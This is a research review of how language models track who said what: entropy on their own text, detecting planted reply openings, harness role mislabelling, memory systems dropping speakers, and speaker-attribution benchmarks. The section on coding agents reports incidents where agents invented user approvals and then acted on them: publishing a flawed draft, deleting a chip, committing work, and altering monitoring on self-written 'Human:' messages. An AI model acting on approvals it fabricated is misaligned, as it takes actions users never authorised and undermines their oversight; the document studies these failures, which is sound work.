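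The effect also depends on post-training, the later stages of training that turn a text predictor into an assistant. The version of Llama without post-training showed no special response to the same answers. This comparison is limited because the assistant version had written the answers, so the earlier version was not processing its own words. A second experiment avoids this problem by having each successive version of OLMo-3, an open 32-billion-parameter model, process its own text.

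| Stage of training | Lower entropy on its own text? |
|---|---|
| Before post-training | No |
| After learning from example replies | Only when the text was in the assistant's turn |
| After learning from pairs of better and worse replies | Yes, in the assistant's turn, in the user's turn and with no tags |
| After reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers | Yes, with a wider gap in all three |

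The second row bears on the argument about style because the wording at that stage was identical in every format, and whether the model showed the effect depended on the role tag. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that tags matter little.

Whether lower entropy amounts to recognising the source is less clear. A model's own text consists mostly of words it would have predicted, and a run of predictable words could make it more confident about the next one without any record of who wrote them. G. and Lindsey found that this is at least part of the story. They added single tokens to a fixed context and compared each token's surprise, S = −log p, with the entropy before it:

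(H′ − H) / H ≈ a · (S − H) / H + β

H′ is the entropy after the new token. The slope a was similar everywhere, so unexpected words made the model less certain in both web text and chat. The constant β was close to zero for web text but strongly negative in chat, where the model became more certain even after words that were exactly as surprising as expected. When the researchers changed the hidden states along directions that track surprise, entropy rose or fell accordingly.

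They also found directions that track entropy itself, but pushing along those did almost nothing. Over a range of 0.93 nats, the output moved by 0.04. Both quantities can be read from the hidden states, but only the first has much effect on what the model does. Entropy is a clear case of information that is present but largely unused, though it concerns the model's certainty and not a source.

### Planting the first words of a reply

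G. and Lindsey also tested whether a model can identify a passage as not its own. They used prefills, words that someone else puts at the start of a model's reply as if the model had written them. The test relies on post-trained models often settling on a topic before they write anything. Across 50 replies to a prompt such as "Think of a food and explain why you find it interesting", the assistant version of Llama-3.1-70B chose from far fewer topics than the version without post-training. When the researchers prefilled an opening about haggis, the assistant version's entropy over the rest of the reply was higher than when the same opening followed a request to describe haggis. The same happened in all eight subjects they tried, and the version without post-training showed the opposite pattern.

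For the explicit test, the researchers told the model there was a 50% chance someone had written its opening. The model answered the question, reviewed its answer and gave a verdict. A language model stores results for every token, and later tokens draw on them. The researchers replaced the results stored at the user's tokens with those from the paired prompt, so the results for "Think of a food" became those for "Describe haggis".

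When the model had freely chosen another food, the swap tended to make it report a planted opening that didn't exist. This happened in all eight subjects for at least one timing of the swap. When the opening about haggis really was planted, the swap made the model stop reporting it. In the five subjects where the model had reliably detected short prefills, its probability of answering "prefilled" fell from between 0.56 and 0.99 to 0.16 for chemical elements and below 0.01 for the other four. G. and Lindsey conclude that the model stores an intention at the user's tokens and compares its reply with that intention.

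They argue that this check uses a different mechanism from the drop in entropy, for two reasons. The first is that the swap still worked when they made it after the model had finished its answer and was about to review it. The answer's hidden states had not changed, so the model must make the comparison when it judges the answer, while its entropy responds to each token as it arrives.

The second reason comes from splitting the effect of the swap into two parts, one along the directions that track surprise and entropy and the other containing everything else. Adding only the first part left the verdict unchanged, and adding only the second reproduced the whole effect. This is good evidence as long as the first part included all the directions that carry surprise. If the mechanisms are separate, a model could respond differently to its own words and still give the wrong answer when asked who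 wrote them.

This experiment does not give enough support for the word "intention", because replacing the stored results at the user's tokens also replaces the request. If the stored request is now "Describe haggis" and the reply is about pizza, the model could treat the reply as suspect because the two don't match, whether or not it ever stored a plan.

In an earlier experiment, reported in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) showed Claude Opus 4.1 a sentence and asked for the first word that came to mind, but put an unrelated word, such as "bread", in the model's reply. When asked in the next turn whether it had meant to say that, the model usually called it an accident. When Lindsey also added a pattern of activity representing bread to the hidden states at the original sentence, the model often accepted the word as intended and sometimes made up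 a reason for it.

Lindsey repeated this with 50 sentence-word pairs. Adding the pattern for a different word, or adding the pattern for bread after the planted reply, did not have the same effect. Lindsey also measured whether the model could still copy out the sentence, to check that the added pattern hadn't overwritten it. The effect was strongest in Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 and weaker in other Claude models. Lindsey describes such abilities as highly unreliable. Each experiment used only one or a few prompts.

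Here the model's judgement depends on something it computed before the reply, which supports the view that it keeps information relevant to the source. But the model has to infer the source from that information. It accepted a word it had not written as its own because the word matched an earlier trace, much as people in Johnson's experiment claimed to have heard words they had imagined in the speaker's voice. A match with an earlier plan is probably better evidence of authorship than style is.

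### From short prompts to real work

The experiments with entropy and planted openings used simple questions and models much weaker than the best current ones. Some of G. and Lindsey's results, including the swap, come from Llama-3.1-70B alone, and the version that suppressed correct verdicts covered only five subjects.

A larger gap is that G. and Lindsey did not test agents, whose contexts alternate between short passages the model wrote and long tool results. They say they don't know how recognition behaves there. If it depends on a running measure of surprise, a two-line command between two pages of search results might be too short for the signal to recover. If it depends instead on a stored plan, that plan may be many thousands of tokens back.

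Newer models show a similar gap between what they can report and what they volunteer. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, replaced some of the assistant's turns in existing conversations. Several models identified the replacements at rates well above chance when asked directly, but almost never mentioned them when asked only to continue the conversation. In a separate test, models often returned to their usual opinion after a different one was planted, without reporting any tampering.

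The view predicts this behaviour, but the same study suggests that the models may sometimes have had no stored knowledge of the source and worked it out from surface clues only when asked. In transcripts of agents and chats, one model did well on coding work and was near chance on chats, while another did the reverse. Leftover formatting also revealed some of the replacements.

### Looking inside a wrong answer

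Most of the research on binding can't show whether this view is right, because it explains how models get the answer right. Prakash and colleagues, for example, analysed only stories that the model had answered correctly. A direct test would be to collect cases in which a model credits a claim to the wrong speaker, then read the binding from its hidden states. If the hidden states also tie the claim to the wrong speaker, or to no speaker, the view is false for those errors.

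Even if a probe finds that the hidden states tie the claim to the right speaker, the rest of the model may have no means of using that information. A further test is to strengthen the correct identifier, which should correct the answer if the model registered the source in a usable form but failed to use it. If the answer stays wrong, the model never had the source in a usable form.

A simpler test, which needs no access to hidden states, is to ask models to check who said something before they answer. If they have the information but do not use it, this should reduce their errors. The test would need to measure d′, which separates sensitivity from response bias, because a prompt to check can also make a model more likely to report a problem whether or not there is one. When Wang, Mahajan and colleagues warned models about possible tampering, both correct detections and false alarms rose.

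## The view that the surrounding software loses the source

Both explanations so far assume that text reaches the model with correct information about who wrote it, but often it doesn't. The harness that builds the context may put a program's message under the user tag or pass on a colleague's remark without the colleague's name. A model that credits such text to the wrong person has read its context correctly, and a better model would make the same mistake.

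### What arrives under the user tag

*role='user' is mostly not human-typed* (sg4tech, 2026) covers 88 conversations with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Of the 17,305 events logged under the user role, 86.7% contained signs that no person had typed them. Most were tool output. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, logs tool output separately.

The raw figure exaggerates the problem, and it comes from one person's logs. Anthropic's format puts tool output in the user's slot but inside a block that identifies it as a tool result, so the model should be able to tell it apart from what the user wrote. Reminders from the harness, which appeared in 3.7% of events, are a clearer case of the problem because Claude Code wrote them into the user's slot as if the user had sent them.

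Software can also label a user's words as the system's. Anthropic's *Mid-conversation system messages and tool changes* describes how developers can relay what a user types while the model is still running tools. They put it under the system tag, with a sentence explaining that the user sent it. Because the tag is wrong, only that sentence correctly identifies who wrote the message.

### An agent that approved its own work

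The incidents that made this view popular happened in Claude Code. *The worst bug I've seen so far in Claude Code* (Dwyer, 2026) describes two of them, both from late January. In one, Dwyer, a programmer, asked the agent to preview an article and list its five worst errors. The agent listed five typos, then wrote that they were all intentional, added "Please deploy," and published the draft, typos included. When Dwyer asked about this, it answered, "Ha, no that was your message!" In the other, the agent failed to finish a search for cheap flights and asked whether to run it again. It then replied to itself, "That's enough, thanks!", and went on in Dwyer's voice about checking the missing routes by hand.

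In April, *Claude mixes up who said what* (Dwyer, 2026) added cases from other people. One user's agent wrote "Tear down the H100 too", referring to an expensive AI chip, then claimed the user had given the order. Another agent asked whether to commit its progress (save it to the project's history) and carried on as though the user had agreed.

Dwyer concluded that the harness was labelling the model's internal reasoning as user messages. That would explain why the model was so sure of itself, since it would have been reading a false label. Some readers doubted this, and Dwyer added their doubts to the article. They had seen similar errors with other models and interfaces, including ChatGPT's website, where a fault in Claude Code could not be the cause. The errors seemed to happen mostly when a conversation was nearing the context limit. In May, a user of Cursor, a different coding program,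 posted a similar report about Claude Opus 4.7 under the title *Agent appears to inject fake user_query / Human transcript*.

The wording also fits the first diagnosis poorly, because mislabeled reasoning would still read like reasoning, and "Please deploy" reads like something a user would type. *Edward James Young's Shortform* describes a case in which the model also wrote the label itself. Young and a colleague had left Claude Code to monitor training runs, and between checks it sometimes wrote itself a message beginning with "Human:". Some of these messages told it to change how it was monitoring, and it did.

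The model first writes something in the user's voice, and later treats those words as the user's. A labelling fault could explain the second step but not the first.

All of these reports are anecdotes. People posted them because they were striking, and nobody counted the sessions without the error, so the reports don't show how common it is.

### What Anthropic changed

Anthropic's release notes are firmer evidence, because they describe a case in which the harness did mislabel the source. In June 2026 Anthropic fixed a fault that made Claude Code treat messages from scheduled tasks and webhooks (automatic messages from other programs) as keyboard input. After the fix, these messages could no longer approve a pending action in auto mode, in which the agent asks the user about fewer steps. *What Claude Code Has Changed in the Past Two Months* (2026), a review of 58 releases, lists related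 changes. For example, a message from another session no longer carries the user's authority, and an agent can give work to a second agent but can't approve that agent's actions on the user's behalf.

A change in July is harder to classify. Claude Code sends the model a notice when a background task finishes, and the notice now states that no human input has occurred. Anthropic said the purpose was "preventing fabricated in-transcript approvals from being acted on". Another user described a closely matching case in the discussion under Young's post. In late March, an agent asked whether to commit its work. After receiving a notice that a background task was complete, the agent wrote "Yes, please commit" and began to act on it before the user interrupted.

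Anthropic called the approval "fabricated", which suggests that the model made it up, but the fix was to change what the harness sends. The model and the harness probably both contributed. A notice arrived where the user's answer would normally come, and the model filled in the answer.

Another fault from the same spring removed a source completely. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (Willison, 2026) quotes Anthropic's account of a March 26 change, which was meant to clear the model's older reasoning once from sessions idle for more than an hour. A bug cleared it again on every later turn, which made Claude seem forgetful and repetitive. Anthropic fixed the bug on April 10. The bug can't explain Dwyer's January incidents because they happened before the change.

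Some systems deliberately discard a model's reasoning. Young points out that many reasoning models lose their private reasoning from earlier turns as soon as the user sends a new message. If the user then asks what the model was thinking, it has no record to look up and can only reconstruct an answer.

### How a memory system loses a speaker

The view is strongest for long-term memory. A memory system stores facts from past conversations outside the context and puts a few back when they seem relevant. *MemFactory* (2026), a toolkit for building such systems, has an extractor, an updater and a retriever. The extractor turns conversation into short, separate facts. The updater compares each new fact with the stored ones and either adds it, changes an existing entry, deletes an outdated or contradicted one, or does nothing. The retriever finds entries that resemble the current question. *Mem0*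 (2025), the paper on a widely tested system of the same name, describes much the same sequence.

Suppose Priya and Tom, the two colleagues planning a workshop in Lisbon, share an assistant with this kind of memory, designed for one user. They disagree about when the day should start.

| Step | What the system has |
|---|---|
| Priya writes on Monday | "Priya: I'd like to start at eight." |
| Extraction | "User prefers to start at 8:00." |
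| Tom writes on Wednesday | "Tom: Please, nothing before ten." |
| Extraction | "User prefers to start at 10:00 or later." |
| Update | The two facts conflict, so the system deletes the older one. |
| Retrieval on Friday, when Priya asks for a schedule | "User prefers to start at 10:00 or later." |
| Reply to Priya | "Since you'd rather not start before ten, I've planned the first talk for 10:00." |

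The reply attributes a statement to the wrong speaker, an error the model could not have avoided. Extraction had replaced both "Priya" and "Tom" with "user", and the update then removed the only sign that two people had disagreed.

Deleting the older fact makes sense when there is one speaker, since people change their minds. In an example from *AtomMem* (2026), an agent finds that a new entry about Yulia's partner conflicts with an older one naming Riccardo, and deletes the older one because it is less recent. If the two claims had come from different people, the same rule would have deleted one person's account. A later step can't recover that account if it works only from the stored facts. *DyadMem* (2026), for example, prompts the model that merges memories to use only the facts already extracted and to assume nothing about the original dialogue.

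Giving each user a separate store would keep Priya's preference safe, but the assistant could no longer tell Priya what Tom wanted. Writing the name into each fact works better, provided the updater can store different preferences for different people. Even then, a fact may need more than one name. *SpeakerMem-R1* (Zheng, Tang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "Alice believes that Bob has agreed", where Alice is the source and the statement is about Bob. A system that records only one of these names could easily treat Alice's belief as Bob's consent.

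### When a summary replaces the conversation

Summaries cause a similar loss within a single conversation. A harness has a model summarise the older messages, then replaces them in the context with the summary. In October 2026, Anthropic (2026) extended this to more versions of Claude Code, for conversations of over 200,000 tokens that a user has left idle.

Suppose the assistant suggested nine o'clock as a compromise, Priya accepted, and Tom had not yet replied. A summary might read "The team settled on a 9:00 start." This is almost true, but the context no longer shows that the assistant proposed the time or that Tom hadn't agreed. If Tom later asks who chose nine o'clock, the model can only guess. Role tags don't help, because the summary is a single block of text written by a model about what several people said.

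This might explain why Dwyer's readers saw errors near the limit of the context, since harnesses often summarise when the context is nearly full. But models also use long contexts less reliably, so a fault in the model could explain the pattern equally well. There is little direct evidence on summaries. Zheng and colleagues write that summaries and merged facts may lose the source, but did not measure how often summaries do.

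### Tests of memory for groups

*GroupMemBench* (Yang, Lai and colleagues, 2026) tests memory systems on about 120,000 generated workplace messages in four fields, including finance and healthcare. A program chose each message's author, recipients and thread, and GPT-5 wrote the text in that author's style. People in these conversations disagree, reverse decisions and use different words for the same thing. Each question comes from a particular user, so the right answer can depend on who is asking.

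The researchers tested five memory systems, using gpt-4o-mini to build the memories and GPT-5 to answer. They also tested BM25, a standard keyword search that ranks the original messages by the words they share with the question and gives rare words more weight. The table shows the percentage of correct answers overall and on three of the six kinds of question: questions about a changed decision, questions worded differently from the evidence, and first-person questions, which depend on who "I" is.

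| Method | Changed decisions | Differing terms | First person | Average, all six kinds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 25.2 | 14.2 | 40.8 | 43.2 |
| Mem0 | 4.7 | 11.3 | 20.4 | 25.7 |
| MemGPT | 17.8 | 20.8 | 28.6 | 28.2 |
| A-Mem | 22.4 | 26.4 | 46.9 | 35.1 |
| HippoRAG | 27.1 | 30.2 | 42.9 | 39.7 |
| Hindsight | 17.8 | 37.7 | 40.8 | 46.0 |

Hindsight had the best average, at 46.0%, but scored only 17.8% on changed decisions, where HippoRAG did best with 27.1%. Keyword search, which takes almost no work to set up, beat four of the five memory systems on average.

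The scores are low partly because Yang and colleagues kept only questions that a search-based baseline failed to answer, and made a question harder whenever the baseline succeeded. The results therefore don't show how often these systems fail on ordinary questions. The comparison between methods is more reliable, since filtering out questions that a search could answer should, if anything, have put BM25 at a disadvantage.

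Yang and colleagues also found that, depending on the method, retrieval missed the supporting message for 41% to 79% of questions. For a further 7% to 24%, the method retrieved the message but GPT-5 still answered wrongly. Most of the errors therefore arose in retrieval, before GPT-5 answered, as this view predicts. Questions with differing terms were an exception, because accuracy on them was mostly below 40% even when the method had found the right message.

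This is weaker evidence about speakers in particular. None of the six kinds of question simply asks who said something, and failing to find a message is different from finding it without the speaker's name. Overwriting also doesn't explain Mem0's 4.7%, the worst score on changed decisions. Yang and colleagues attribute that score to Mem0 keeping obsolete statements alongside the new ones.

Mem0 still scored far below BM25 with models newer than gpt-4o-mini, which dates from 2024. When Zheng and colleagues repeated the test with two 2026 models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GPT-5.6-luna, writing the memories and doing all the other work, Mem0 got 20% to 22%, against 45% to 46% for BM25. They also ran two other benchmarks. *SocialMemBench* (Owolabi, 2026) has 1,031 questions about invented social groups of 4 to 30 people. Some ask who dissented from a decision, and some depend on crediting the right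 person after that person has left the group. EverMemBench is about colleagues working together. These are the percentages of correct answers with GPT-5.6-luna.

| What the model received | GroupMemBench | SocialMemBench | EverMemBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole conversation | too long | 71.3 | too long |
| Messages found by BM25 | 46.2 | 30.0 | 56.3 |
| Memories from Mem0 | 20.3 | 14.0 | 24.4 |
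| Memories from A-Mem | 26.6 | 46.6 | 40.2 |
| Memories from HippoRAG | 27.1 | 61.3 | 57.6 |

The middle column is probably the best evidence for this view. The same model answered the same questions, and it scored 71.3% with the whole conversation but only 14.0% with Mem0's memories instead. The size of the drop depends heavily on the memory system's design, since HippoRAG lost only 10 points. Keeping the original wording isn't enough to prevent it, since BM25 does that and still did badly, perhaps because a keyword search can easily miss what one quiet member of the group said. Zheng and colleagues were testing these systems against one of their own, which stores the speaker with each message, so they had some interest in the others doing badly. But the model scored higher with the whole conversation than with their system, which doesn't help their case.

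### Correct labels, wrong attributions

Models also misattribute text that is correctly labeled. GPT-5.6-luna got 29% of the SocialMemBench questions wrong even when it was given the whole conversation, with no memory system involved. The probe readings of Ye and colleagues are further evidence, because the tags in that work reached the model intact.

According to Anthropic, developers can place a system message right after a tool result, and most Claude models follow it. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5, however, may treat it as untrusted text and ignore it, because Anthropic trained them to resist instructions hidden in tool results. In these cases the surrounding software has labelled the message correctly, but the model apparently relies on the message's position instead of its label.

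A defender of this view could reply that the harness itself should mark pasted text, since markers helped so much in the test by Panthi and colleagues. That would fix missing labels, but not the cases in which the model went against a label that was there.

### Recording what the model received

A complete record of the model's input would settle most of the argument about coding agents. In a forum comment, nissa seru suggests passing Claude Code's traffic through a local program that saves exactly what the model receives. Claude Code's own transcripts may not be enough, because they may omit text that the harness inserted. If a false approval appears under the user tag in the complete record, the harness put it there. If it appears in the assistant's own turn, correctly tagged, and the model still treats it as the user's, then the view is wrong about that incident. Young's "Human:" messages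 are probably of the second kind.

Researchers can test this view on memory systems by putting the speakers' names back into the stored facts, changing nothing else, and asking the same questions again. If the scores hardly change, the missing names did not cause the errors. An easier check is to see whether the retrieved text named the right person for each wrong answer on a group benchmark. Where it did, the software had kept the source and the model made the mistake.

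## Can models tell speakers apart?

Telling two outside speakers apart is the simplest form of external source monitoring, and the three views predict different mistakes. If models infer the speaker from how text sounds, they should confuse people who talk alike and attribute a remark to whoever was most likely to make it, even when the transcript names somebody else. If they represent the speaker but don't always use that information, errors should depend more on the number of speakers and how far back the remark is than on how people talk. If the surrounding software loses the source, a model should make very few errors when every remark reaches it with the right name attached.

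### Novels

Novels are the easiest material because novelists want readers to know who is talking, but they don't always name the speaker. In *Pride and Prejudice*, Mrs Bennet tells her husband that he must call on Mr Bingley, and the narrator adds "said Mrs. Bennet". Researchers call this an explicit quotation because it has a verb of speech and a name. Mr Bennet's refusal is an implicit quotation. The narrator adds nothing, so readers have to work out who is talking from the alternation of turns and from what he says. A little later he calls such visits "an etiquette I despise", and the narrator adds only "said he". This is an anaphoric quotation, which uses a pronoun or a common noun instead of the name.

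A small general-purpose model, Llama-3-8b, has identified speakers in novels more accurately than BookNLP+, the best specialised system at the time. *Evaluating LLMs for Quotation Attribution in Literary Texts* (Michel, Epure and colleagues, 2024) tested Llama on long passages with numbered quotations and a list of the characters and their various names. Across 22 novels, it named the right speaker 90.6% of the time, against 78.5% for BookNLP+. The whole gain came from anaphoric and implicit quotations (89.1% against 68.9%). On explicit quotations, which name the speaker, Llama did slightly worse.

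Llama may simply have memorised the classics. To check, the researchers gave it the title, the author and a passage in which they had replaced the speaker's name with one of the same gender that doesn't appear in the book. Llama should give the original name if it relies on memory and the new name if it relies on the passage. Across the novels, its accuracy was almost unrelated to its tendency to give the original name (a correlation of 0.09) but was higher where it tended to give the new one (0.52). Memory seemed to help a little with explicit quotations.

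The researchers also tested a novel published after Llama's training data ended. Llama-3-8b identified the right speaker for 97.9% of the quotations, but BookNLP+ did so for 98.5%, so the book may just have been easy. The larger Llama-3-70b made only 3 mistakes in 1,442 quotations. Memorisation therefore doesn't explain most of the result.

A much smaller model has since overtaken Llama-3-8b on the same 22 novels, which contain over 35,000 quotations. Michel, Attali and Epure (2026), in *Fast and Accurate Quotation Attribution in Literary Texts*, trained an encoder, a type of language model that processes text but doesn't write any. For each quotation q, it gives a score s(q, m) to every nearby mention m of a character, such as "Mr. Bennet" or "he", and picks the mention with the highest score. Training raises the probability of the right speaker, which adds up all the mentions that refer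 to that person:

P(right speaker of q) = Σ_{m in G} exp s(q, m) / Σ_{m in M} exp s(q, m)

M is the set of all mentions in the passage, and G is the subset that refers to the true speaker. The table shows the share of quotations each model attributed correctly.

| Kind of quotation | Llama-3-8b | Small specialised model |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit | 94.9% | 99.3% |
| Anaphoric | 93.1% | 95.5% |
| Implicit | 81.8% | 89.3% |
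| All | 89.8% | 94.5% |

The specialised model had the advantage of training on other novels that people had annotated in the same way. It is also more than 1,000 times faster. Its error rate is still about 15 times as high on implicit quotations as on explicit ones, which have the speaker's name next to them.

The best version attributes all the quotations in a passage together. A version that attributed them one at a time reached 92.6%. Michel and colleagues traced the difference to the encoder's ability to link two distant mentions of the same character. The encoder could already do this before they trained it on quotations, but training on one quotation at a time preserved less of the ability. This gives some support to the second view, because both versions started with the same information and one kept it more usable. But implicit quotations have no label, so novels are a poor test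 of whether models ignore labels.

### Meetings and chats

A meeting transcript usually names the speaker before every turn, but models still sometimes credit the wrong person. *Evaluation-as-Search* (Khairy, Hosseinkashi and colleagues, 2026) defines speaker misattribution as assigning a statement, proposal or objection to the wrong participant. *DIAL-SUMMER* (Ramnath, Chitsazan and colleagues, 2026), a study of errors in conversation summaries, uses the term when a summary swaps the speakers or refers to the wrong one.

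Ramnath and colleagues illustrate the error with a chat about cooking. A user asks for a steak and mushroom recipe, the assistant finds one, and the user replies that it sounds very yummy. The faulty summary reads, "The assistant found the recipe to sound very yummy." The summary reports the user's comment correctly but attributes it to the assistant, so a reader who checked only the content would find nothing wrong.

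To find out how often meeting assistants make such errors, Khairy and colleagues built a system that searches for questions an assistant answers badly. One model plans which kinds of question to try next, based on earlier bad answers, and another turns the plan into questions a participant might ask. A judge model then scores each answer without access to the reason for the question. The researchers tested three OpenAI models as assistants on 20 transcripts of design meetings, research meetings and parliamentary sessions.

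Speaker misattribution accounted for 16.0% of the 1,049 bad answers, making it the third most common of eight error categories. The most common error was turning a vague remark into a confident claim (27.3%), followed by unsupported counts and lists (16.9%). Presenting a tentative idea as a decision accounted for 13.4%, and inventing tasks or commitments for 10.4%. Errors in these last two categories can also attribute to people things they didn't say, because an assistant that invents a commitment usually credits it to somebody.

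| Assistant | Questions answered badly | Share of bad answers with the wrong speaker | Wrong speaker, per 1,000 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-chat | 5.2% | 10.7% | about 6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 10.1% | 13.5% | about 14 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 15.3% | 19.5% | about 30 |

The last column is the product of the other two, so it is only approximate. It probably overstates the problem for everyday use, because the system was looking for hard questions. In a separate comparison on five of the transcripts, the system found 2.5 times as many bad answers as a version that chose kinds of question at random. The differences between models are still large. The strongest model credited the wrong speaker about a fifth as often as the weakest, a steeper drop than for bad answers in general.

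In the meetings, more speakers did not mean more errors, contrary to the second view. GPT-5.2-chat answered 7.0% of questions badly in design meetings with four speakers and 3.4% in parliamentary sessions with 7 to 105 speakers. These figures cover every kind of bad answer, not just misattributions. The parliamentary transcripts also had far fewer turns, and members of parliament speak in a fixed order and in complete sentences. The comparison therefore shows only that having many speakers isn't enough to cause a high rate of bad answers.

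Chats between one person and one assistant should be easier still. Ramnath and colleagues had Llama-3.3-70B summarise 192 of them. Human annotators found at least one error in who spoke or in what order in 24% of the summaries, so at most 24% contained a misattribution. They found that 62% changed or added to what was said. Every turn in the chats was labelled with its speaker, so lost labels can't explain the misattributions. Llama-3.3-70B is an older model, and a better one would probably make fewer errors.

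Using another model to check the summary is only partly reliable. When Ramnath and colleagues asked models to spot misattributions, GPT-5 scored 71% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 73%. Their measure weights faulty and sound summaries equally, so guessing would score 50%. The judge model that Khairy and colleagues used seemed to do much better, marking down 93 of 95 answers in which they had deliberately swapped a speaker. That test counted only the errors it caught, so it can't rule out that the judge flags too many answers, though separate checks showed that it was right about most of those it flagged. Planted errors in a short answer may also be easier to spot than natural ones in a summary.

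### Recognising words and recognising voices

Speech is harder because a recording has no names attached to its turns. A system has to recognise the words and work out which of them came from the same voice. Many products use a separate program to transcribe the words. If that program doesn't label the speakers, the language model receives one undivided stream of text with no record of who said what.

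In *M3-SLU*, Kwon, Kang and colleagues (2025) tried to test the two abilities separately. They took recordings of dinner parties, business meetings and other conversations, each more than a minute long, and wrote nearly 13,000 questions. Some ask for a detail, such as a place or an object that a speaker mentioned. The others are true-or-false questions about whether the same person made two given statements.

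| Model and what it received | Detail questions | Same-speaker questions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, perfect transcript with speaker labels | 95.8% | 57.9% |
| Mistral-7B, perfect transcript with speaker labels | 87.2% | 54.1% |
| Mistral-24B, automatic transcript with speaker labels | 80.7% | 65.4% |
| Voxtral-24B, recording | 83.8% | 51.7% |
| Qwen3-Omni-30B, recording | 77.6% | 57.6% |

Random guessing would score 50% on the same-speaker questions, so all of these models did badly. Kwon and colleagues conclude that models can capture what people said but not who said it. The first two rows make this more puzzling, because those models read text with speaker labels. They only had to find two remarks and compare the names, without recognising any voices.

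Small models may fail the same-speaker questions because they can't combine the steps, even when they can find each speaker. These questions need two lookups and a comparison, while the detail questions need one lookup, which a model can often do from the topic alone. This explanation is simpler than the second view, though the result also looks like good evidence for that view. The larger Mistral model did best despite having a worse transcript, which fits the simpler explanation.

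A stronger model does well once it has speaker labels. For *MP-Bench*, Shih, Kuan and colleagues (2026) generated conversations in which three people with synthetic voices argue about a simple question, such as which continent has the most countries. One of them then asks an AI assistant something about the discussion. When the right answer was a speaker's name, Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 27.3% of questions correctly from a transcript without labels, slightly below the 33.3% expected from guessing. With a label such as "Speaker 1" on each turn, it answered 93.9% correctly, even though it still had to work out from the conversation which name belonged to which number. From the recording, it answered 78.3% correctly.

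Part of this gap is built into the test, because the researchers kept only questions that a language model could answer with the speakers' names but not without them. Comparing the labelled transcript with the recording is more informative, and it suggests that difficulty recognising the voices lowered scores by about 16 percentage points.

Ten of the 12 voice agents in the study are designed to reply in real time, and these did far worse. The best of them, Covo-Audio, got 37.4% of the names right, and Gemini 3.1 Live got 5.8%. Scores can fall below chance because the judge counted "I don't know" as wrong. The same weakness affects when an agent speaks. In a word game where agents should answer only after one particular player, their timing was no better than chance. Gemini 3.1 Pro, given a labelled transcript, got 98.4%.

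Shih and colleagues chose voices that were easy to distinguish. When they gave Covo-Audio similar voices instead, its score on questions about names fell from 18 out of 40 to zero. Garrison and colleagues' word-pair experiment showed that people also find similar sources harder to tell apart. But someone who confused three voices would still guess correctly about a third of the time, while Covo-Audio got no names right. It may have stopped distinguishing the speakers altogether, or stopped offering a name. The test used one model and only 40 of these questions.

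### Following the voice or the likely content

A model can do well on a test of telling voices apart by guessing from what was said. If someone in a meeting says that the budget is too tight and someone later asks for cheaper materials, they are probably the same person. *HEAR Who Said What* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test that can detect this kind of guessing.

Their benchmark has about 2,400 multiple-choice questions, each with five possible answers, on 887 real recordings with an average of four speakers. Some questions test only whether a model can hear that the speaker has changed. Others play a voice and ask which of five sentences that person said, or show a sentence and ask which of five voices said it. On this last kind, where guessing would score 20%, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 94.1% and GPT-4o's audio version scored 60.3%. Most of the open models among the 20 tested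 scored close to chance, and the leading models did worse when speakers overlapped.

To test for guessing, the researchers used pairs of recordings. They took a conversation and re-created one remark in a clone of another participant's voice, leaving every word and the order of the turns unchanged. This changes the right answer to the question, because a different person now makes the remark. A model that ignores voices will give the same answer to both recordings, so it must get at least one wrong.

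The psychologists' model for separating remembering from guessing also applies to these pairs. Let d be the share of pairs in which a language model uses the voices and gets both recordings right. In the remaining pairs it relies on the content, which gives the right answer for the original recording with probability g and doesn't help with the altered one. Its score on the originals is d + (1 − d)g, and its score on both recordings is d. The table applies these formulas to the questions that ask which remark came from the same person as another. The first two columns of figures show the measured scores, and g is calculated from them.

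| Model | Right on the original | Right on both (d) | Right when going by content (g) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.2% | 47.6% | 93% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 91.9% | 40.5% | 86% |
| GPT-4o audio | 80.0% | 15.7% | 76% |
| Qwen3-Omni-30B | 59.5% | 8.6% | 56% |
| A2R (Qwen3-Omni-30B after special training) | 91.6% | 70.8% | 71% |

On these assumptions, even the best general model used the voices in only about half of the pairs. Its near-perfect score on the original recordings came largely from guessing well. People guess similarly when they don't remember a source, but the model still has the recording.

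The estimate probably understates how well models tell speakers apart. A cloned voice may be a poor match for the real one, so a model that listened carefully could still get the altered recording wrong. Lee and colleagues guarded against this by keeping only pairs where people agreed that the clone matched the intended speaker. A better control would replace the remark with a clone of the original speaker's own voice, which leaves the right answer unchanged. Any drop in accuracy would then be due to the cloning.

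The last row of the table shows Qwen3-Omni-30B after Lee and colleagues trained it on about 60,000 questions, including many on recordings with swapped voices. During training, the model first wrote a transcript with a speaker tag on every turn and then answered from it. They rewarded both correct transcripts and correct answers. Its accuracy at matching a sentence to a voice rose from 26.1% to 80.1%. On the pairs in the table, it rose from 8.6% to 70.8%, well ahead of Gemini 3.1 Pro, although Gemini remained better on the benchmark as a whole.

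Leaving the swapped voices out of the training data lowered accuracy on pairs, averaged over all the reasoning questions, from 60.0% to 43.0%. The training also helped on other tasks. In one, two people describe what they like, and one of them then asks a question whose answer depends on who is asking. The original model answered 61.3% correctly and A2R 97.7%, where guessing would give 50%. With human recordings instead of synthetic speech, A2R answered 49 of 50 such questions correctly.

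Lee and colleagues' training method bears directly on the second view. They froze the parts of the system that turn sound into input for the language model and trained only the language model, so its input was the same before and after training. That input must already have contained information about voices, but the original model made little use of it. This shows only that the original model could have identified speakers, not that it did. Asking models without this training to tag the speakers in a transcript didn't help, so the training must have done more than remind the model to track speakers.

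### When the claim is false

A model that can recognize a claim as false may change it, drop it or argue with it when asked who believes it. *Belief in the Machine* (Suzgun, Gur and colleagues, 2024; published version 2025) tests whether models distinguish what someone believes from what is true. Stanford University's *Why AI still struggles to tell fact from belief* (2025) gives an example from James Zou, one of the researchers. A user tells ChatGPT that they believe humans use only 10% of their brains, then asks what fraction they, the user, believe humans use. ChatGPT explains that the idea is a myth but doesn't answer the question.

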